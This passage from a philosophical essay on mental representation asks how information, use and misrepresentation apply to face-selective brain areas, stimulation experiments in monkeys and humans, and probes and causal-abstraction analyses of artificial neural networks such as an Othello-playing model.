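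A decoder could therefore have used either pattern, but people's answers seem to have depended only on the later area's. The early areas still matter, since visual information reaches the later area through them. The result suggests only that the rest of the brain did not use the particular pattern that the scanner picked up in the early areas. The link between the later pattern and the answers is also a correlation, so something else, such as how alert people were, might have affected both.

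### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues, whose distinction between useful, usable and used information appeared earlier in the discussion of the rat's map, sort scientists' ideas of representation into three levels. Each level treats error differently.

| Level | What makes a state a representation | What counts as misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | It depends statistically on something in the world | Nothing |
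| 2. Usable | It carries information relevant to the system's goals, in a format the system could use | A state that fails the task, or that a decoder of the assumed kind gets wrong |
| 3. Used | It affects what the system does | A state that causes a failure by having effects that would suit a different situation |

To see why the first level leaves no room for error, consider someone wearing glasses that swap left and right. Suppose an object is equally likely to be on either side, and that her visual system goes into one state for left and another for right. The glasses exchange the two states. With or without them, her visual state removes all doubt about where the object is, which amounts to exactly one bit of information:

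information = uncertainty before − uncertainty after = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

With the glasses on she reaches the wrong way, but a measure of information cannot explain why, because the amount has not changed.

At the third level, we look for the state that made her arm move as if the object were on the other side. Baker and colleagues add that we could also call this misuse, since her visual system still has good information about the object but uses it wrongly to guide her reach. Use-based theorists probably should not accept this description. If a state's content depends on how the rest of the system normally responds to it, then a state that normally guides the arm to the left means that the object is on the left, which is false here. We can call the state correct but misused only if something other than its normal use determines what it means.

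At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which level they had in mind when thinking about representation, and which level they used in their publications. Some reported thinking at a higher level than they published at, but nobody reported the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but the result fits the fact that use is harder to demonstrate than information.

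### The face area and the electrical socket

The fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain, responds more strongly to faces than to most other things. People sometimes see a face in an electrical socket. Baker and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that a socket can produce exactly the same response in this area as a face, although they note that real recordings show a difference.

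Suppose the area responds in this way 100 times, 95 times to faces and 5 times to sockets. At the first level, the response represents *face or face-like object* and is right every time, which is the disjunction problem again. If the area's task is to help identify other people, the five responses to sockets are errors. But suppose the person is a photographer collecting pictures of anything that looks like a face. For that task, all 100 responses are correct, even though the neurons have not changed.

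As with the rat's map, use-based theorists have to settle which task matters, and they can appeal to history to do so. Our ancestors presumably benefited from noticing other people but not from noticing face-like patterns on inanimate objects. On Millikan's theory, the response would then mean *face* and be false of the socket. Neander could reply that the visual system responds to a certain arrangement of features, which the socket has, so the response is true of it. The choice between *face* and *face-like* is much like the one between *frog food* and *small, dark, moving thing*.

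However, the frog swallows the pellet, while a person who sees a face in a socket does not greet it, so other parts of her brain must have information that the socket is not a person. This makes it harder to say what the face area's response is for, because she can use it to spot a friend, enjoy a resemblance or draw a cartoon. The response could still be a mistake, since one part of a system can correct another part's mistake.

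Assumptions about format can also determine what counts as an error. Suppose exactly one of two neurons fires for a face, and both or neither fire for a socket. A decoder that applies this rule never makes a mistake. A linear decoder, which compares a weighted sum of the two neurons' activity with a threshold, can classify at most three of the four patterns correctly. If the next stage of the brain works like the linear decoder, it will misclassify at least one pattern. Neuroscientists often use linear decoders because they assume the brain can easily do something similar, but Baker and colleagues point out that even single neurons can do more than linear decoding.

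### Stimulating the face area

An experimenter can test for use more directly by changing the activity and seeing whether behaviour changes to match. In *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) trained two macaque monkeys to look at one of two targets to report whether a picture showed a face. Each picture appeared for 54 milliseconds with some of its pixels replaced by random noise. Correct answers earned a drop of juice. When the picture was pure noise, the monkey got juice at random half the time.

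The team first measured how each site in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex responded to faces and to other pictures. They called a site face-selective if its average response to faces exceeded its average response to other pictures by more than one standard deviation. They passed a weak current through 31 face-selective sites and 55 other sites, for 50 milliseconds at a time, while the monkeys did the task. At 19 of the 31 face-selective sites, stimulation made the monkeys significantly more likely to answer "face". It did so at only one of the other 55, and it never made them significantly more likely to answer "not a face".

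To measure the size of the effect, Afraz and colleagues fitted a curve to the monkeys' answers. Leaving out the differences between stimulation times, it is:

P("face") = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx + s))

Here x runs from −100 for a clear picture of something else to 100 for a clear face, and s is the effect of the current, which is 0 when the current is off. The constants a and b describe the monkey's bias and its sensitivity to the picture. With invented values of a = 0, b = 0.05 and s = 1, the current raises the chance of a "face" answer from 50 to 73 per cent for pure noise (x = 0), and from 27 to 50 per cent for a faint picture of something else (x = −20). The current therefore has the same effect as raising x by s/b = 20.

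The monkeys might have noticed the current itself and responded to that, a possibility that *Playing the electric light orchestra* raises for experiments of this kind. But this would not easily explain why the effect depended on the site and timing of the current. The effect was larger at more face-selective sites (the correlation was 0.64 for current applied 50 to 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared). There was no such relationship for current applied in the first 50 milliseconds, before these neurons normally respond to a picture. The monkeys also had no incentive to treat the current as a cue, because they tended to lose the most juice at the sites where it shifted their answers most.

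The lost juice, like the mice's wasted licks, also helps show when the activity is in error. The monkeys had learned to answer "face" because this brought them juice when the picture showed a face, so on a theory like Shea's the artificial activity is false when the picture shows something else. But we can't tell from the rewards whether the activity means *face* or *face-like*. Afraz and colleagues included masks and sculptures among the faces, so the monkeys also got juice for answering "face" to some things that were only face-like.

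Suppressing neurons complements stimulating them because it shows whether an animal needs them for a task. Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo (2015) used this method in *Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons* to show that face neurons help monkeys tell male faces from female ones. So the same neurons may have more than one use, and a mistake about whether something is a face differs from a mistake about whose face it is.

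*Facephenes and rainbows* (Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues, 2017) describes a patient who, unlike a monkey, could say what he saw when his brain was stimulated. Doctors had placed strips of electrodes on his brain, some of them over the face area. According to Discover's *Facephenes*, he was a 26-year-old man with epilepsy, and the doctors were looking for the source of his seizures. When the researchers stimulated the face area, he saw an illusory face on whatever he was looking at, including a ball and a featureless box. Stimulating nearby sites that responded to colour made him see rainbows. He reported no other change in the objects.

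Researchers can decode information about objects other than faces from face-selective areas, and Schalk and colleagues asked whether the brain uses it. If the brain used this information to perceive a ball, we might expect stimulating these areas to change how the ball looked, but stimulation only added a face. They therefore warn against assuming that any information scientists can decode from the brain affects behaviour.

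That result came from a single patient, and other results are less clear. *Perceiving electrical stimulation of identified human visual areas* found that people rarely noticed stimulation of the face area, and none reported seeing a face. In monkeys, *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects* found that stimulating face-selective regions strongly distorted how faces looked. It had no effect on how many other objects looked, but it did affect some, such as apples and cartoon houses. So the monkeys' brains seem to use these regions for more than faces, which gives some support to *face-like*.

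The patient's report also doesn't show whether the activity represented a face or only something face-like. He said he saw a face on the box, but people also say they see a face in an electrical socket. Either way, the activity misrepresented the box, which was featureless and neither a face nor like one.

### What a probe finds in a neural network

Researchers have far better access to artificial neural networks than to brains, because they can record and change the activity of every unit in a network. These simple units are arranged in layers, and each layer's activity depends on the previous layer's activity and the strengths of the connections between them. Training adjusts these strengths to bring the network's outputs closer to those its trainers want.

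In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity in a network represents some property. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, summarise them as follows:

1. **Information.** The pattern carries information about the property.
2. **Use.** The system uses this information to perform its task.
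3. **Misrepresentation.** It is possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property.

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues described a network that learned the board game Othello, and their work shows how researchers test the first two. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a grid of 64 squares and capture each other's discs by trapping them between two of their own. The network received lists of moves, each naming a square, but never a picture of the board. It was trained to predict which moves would be legal next.

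The researchers used a probe, which is a decoder for networks, to look for the state of the board in the network's internal activity. The probe learns from examples that pair the network's internal state with the correct label, such as whether a square is black, white or empty. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses this network to explain the method, and *Conditional probing* (2021) sets out the general procedure.

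A successful probe may not show that the network itself worked out the information the probe recovers. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a language model's internal states contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. They cannot contain more, because the network computes them from the sentence. Similarly, a list of Othello moves already determines where every disc is, so a powerful enough probe could learn the rules and compute the board from the moves, even if the network had not.

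Researchers therefore often prefer simple probes, as neuroscientists prefer linear decoders. Li and colleagues found that linear probes did poorly on the Othello network and that more complex ones did well. Neel Nanda and others then found that linear probes also worked if they looked for something slightly different, namely whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The two questions are closely related. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The colour c of the disc, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then:

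c = m × t

A linear probe can add m and t but cannot multiply them, so it can detect whose disc it is and still fail to detect the disc's colour. The two neurons that distinguished faces from sockets posed the same difficulty. A probe may therefore fail because it tests for the wrong property, not because the information is missing.

To test for use, Li and colleagues changed the network's internal activity so that the probe read one disc as the other colour, without changing the list of moves. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when no series of legal moves could have produced it. This is strong evidence that the network used the information the probe had found.

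*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes a similar test for language models, in which making an internal state less accurate should make the model's answers worse in a way that fits the change. The fit matters because damaging almost any part of a network could make its answers worse. According to Geiger and colleagues, researchers have since used linear methods to look for internal variables in language models that do arithmetic, recall facts or judge whether statements are true.

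Comparisons between networks need the same caution as probes. Some researchers have found that the internal activity of different models becomes more similar as the models grow, and suggest that all of them are coming to represent one underlying reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that similar activity cannot show what either model represents, because two networks could confuse dogs with horses in the same way. They also cite Gröger and others (2026), who found that larger models provide more opportunities for accidental correlations. Controlling for this removed much of the reported similarity, although some more local similarity remained.

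### An algorithm that almost fits

The third criterion is harder to test, because we can't identify a misrepresentation without knowing what the state should have been. Geiger and colleagues approach the problem through a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The task is to judge whether the relation within one pair of objects, same or different, matches the relation within a second pair. The correct answer is "yes" for two stars followed by two moons, and also for a star and a moon followed by a circle and a square. It is "no" for two stars followed by a circle and a square.

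A simple algorithm for this has three steps:

1. Set B₁ to 1 if the first two objects are the same, and to 0 if they differ.
2. Set B₂ to 1 if the last two objects are the same, and to 0 if they differ.
3. Answer "yes" if B₁ = B₂, and "no" if not.

The paper also describes a small hand-built network that does the same job. Suppose each object is a number, x₁ to x₄. One pair of units in the network registers the difference p = |x₁ − x₂| and another pair registers q = |x₃ − x₄|. The network's output, slightly rearranged, is:

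y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

An output of 0 means "yes", and anything larger means "no". If both pairs match, p and q are 0, so y is 0. If p and q are both 1, the second term outweighs the first and y is again 0. If only one pair matches, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the answer is "no".

B₂ corresponds to the two units that register q taken together, not to any single unit in this network. To check this, we run the network on two matching pairs, which gives "yes", and then copy in the activity that the q units have when the second pair differs. The algorithm predicts that changing B₂ from 1 to 0 will change the answer to "no", and the network's output does change from 0 to 0.01. If every such intervention on the network has the same result as the corresponding change to the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that it leaves out detail but gets the causes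 and effects right.

In networks trained on the task, each variable tends to be spread over many units. In earlier work, Geiger and two of his collaborators, among others, could not match the algorithm's variables to separate groups of units in a trained network. But they found the algorithm after they rotated the coordinates in which they described a layer's activity.

Suppose a trained network fits this algorithm almost perfectly. Its ten shapes form 100 ordered pairs, and it handles 99 of them correctly. But a hexagon followed by an octagon puts it into the state it normally has for two identical shapes. If it receives two stars and then a hexagon and an octagon, it answers "yes" when the answer should be "no". Geiger and colleagues say it is natural to conclude that the network misrepresents the hexagon and octagon as the same shape, and that this helps explain its wrong answer.

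However, another algorithm fits the network perfectly. Its second step sets B₂ to 1 if the two objects are the same *or* if they are a hexagon followed by an octagon. On this description, the network's state is correct, just as the chess program's grid is correct if the program is playing schess. We can say that the network made an error only if we have a reason to prefer the simple algorithm, which fits less well.

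Geiger and colleagues mention two possible reasons. One is that describing systems by simple algorithms may generally lead to better predictions. This is plausible as a policy, since researchers who add an exception for every odd result will often be recording noise. But it does not help much here, because the two algorithms make the same prediction for every new shape, and the complicated one is right about the hexagon and the octagon.

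The other reason is that the larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it. If training continues and the trainers mark this answer as wrong, the exception will probably disappear. The simple algorithm then describes what the network is moving towards, even though the complicated one better describes what it does now.

The second reason is better, because simplicity can give the wrong result. Suppose a network learns the past tenses of English verbs. The rule "add -ed" fits most of its outputs, but its output for "go" is "went", which nobody would call a mistake. The training examples support this exception to the simple rule, but not the confusion of the hexagon with the octagon.

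Whether a network implements an algorithm also depends on which mappings between the two we allow. Geiger and colleagues report a proof by Sutter and others (2025) that, if we allow any mapping, every network that meets some modest conditions implements every algorithm for the task it solves. This is close to Millikan's complaint that a structure matches indefinitely many things until something determines how to read it. Geiger and colleagues accept that such mappings give us some control over the network, but they doubt that all of them provide good explanations. A mapping unrelated to how the network works will probably not help us predict what it does with new inputs.

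Some philosophers would drop the third criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own, so a test for whether a state represents does not need to include misrepresentation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* also finds the criterion redundant for its purposes. They may be right that researchers can often detect a representation without first finding an error. But to establish what the state represents, researchers still have to say when it would be false, and the hexagon and the octagon show that information and use may not determine this.

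### Training, design and interpretation

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever imagine a case in which an output can be correct by one standard and incorrect by another. Lucie applies for a mortgage, and a neural network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550, which is too low. Programmers had trained the network on millions of old cases, each scored by a human assessor, and had adjusted it to bring its scores closer to the assessors'. With other training data, the same network might have learned to predict people's political affiliation or favourite films.

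Suppose a human assessor would also have given Lucie a score of 550, but she would have repaid every loan. The score is correct if the standard comes from what training rewarded, since it matches the assessor's, but wrong if the standard comes from the bank's purpose of finding out who is creditworthy. The score would also be correct for a sociologist using the same network to study the assessors' prejudices.

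The designer's purpose seems the most natural standard for such outputs. The bank built SmartCredit to assess credit, and would not be satisfied if the system had faithfully copied the assessors' mistakes. But that purpose, like the thermostat's, has to come from people whose thoughts already have content, so it cannot explain content in general. It is also of little help in interpreting the inside of the network. The programmers had no purpose in mind for the unit whose output is 13,483, and when Lucie asks what that output means, the bank replies that it does not mean anything by itself.

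Training better explains how internal states get their content. The Othello network was rewarded only for predicting legal moves, but tracking the board helped it make these predictions, so training preserved and strengthened the connections that did the tracking. On a theory like Shea's, the resulting states can represent the board because their match with the board explains the network's success. Landau and Keren likewise suggest that a network's states could get functions from learning, design and stabilisation, without any evolutionary history.

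However, it is not always clear what training rewarded. *What does it mean to represent?* (Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, 2022) discusses a network that learns to judge the age of faces but may have learned only to detect features such as wrinkles. If someone paints wrinkles on a young face, the network classifies the face as old. The paper argues that the network has made no mistake from its own perspective, because it has correctly indicated wrinkles.

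If the trainers labelled each face with the person's real age, a defender of the training standard can disagree. The network produced the right answers during training by responding to wrinkles, but those answers counted as right because they matched the people's ages. The network's answer is therefore false of the painted face, as *frog food* is false of the pellet. This is a good reply for the network's answer, but an earlier layer might still correctly represent wrinkles, because it contributed to the network's success by matching them.

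On the third view, the standard depends on whoever is explaining the network. Geiger and colleagues hold that a good explanation suits the aims of the people who want it. An engineer trying to repair the shape network will want the simple algorithm, because it identifies what went wrong, while someone trying to fool the network will want the complicated one, because it describes which shapes to use. Both descriptions are useful. But the people who trained the network marked some answers as right and others as wrong, and this is a fact about the network's history that doesn't depend on who is explaining it. If that fact can settle which answers are errors, there is less reason to leave the question to the interpreter. The interpreter is most useful where the history doesn't settle the question, or where people have given an old network a new job.

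Following Bickhard, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya reject all standards outside the system. In their view, a system represents something only if it can detect that it was wrong. They simulated a small circuit with a unit for salt, which becomes active when the circuit registers something white. Other connections encode what salt should taste like. If the circuit then registers tasting without saltiness, an error unit becomes active and shuts the salt unit down. By contrast, a network that only estimates age from a picture of a face has no way to check its answer. An error signal changed its connections during training, but that signal depended on labels people supplied.

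Unlike the age network, the salt circuit detects a conflict between its states. But as with the rat whose food dispenser broke, an error signal does not show that the state it corrects was false. If the salt were real and the taste detector had failed, the error unit would still shut down the salt unit, even though the salt unit was correct.
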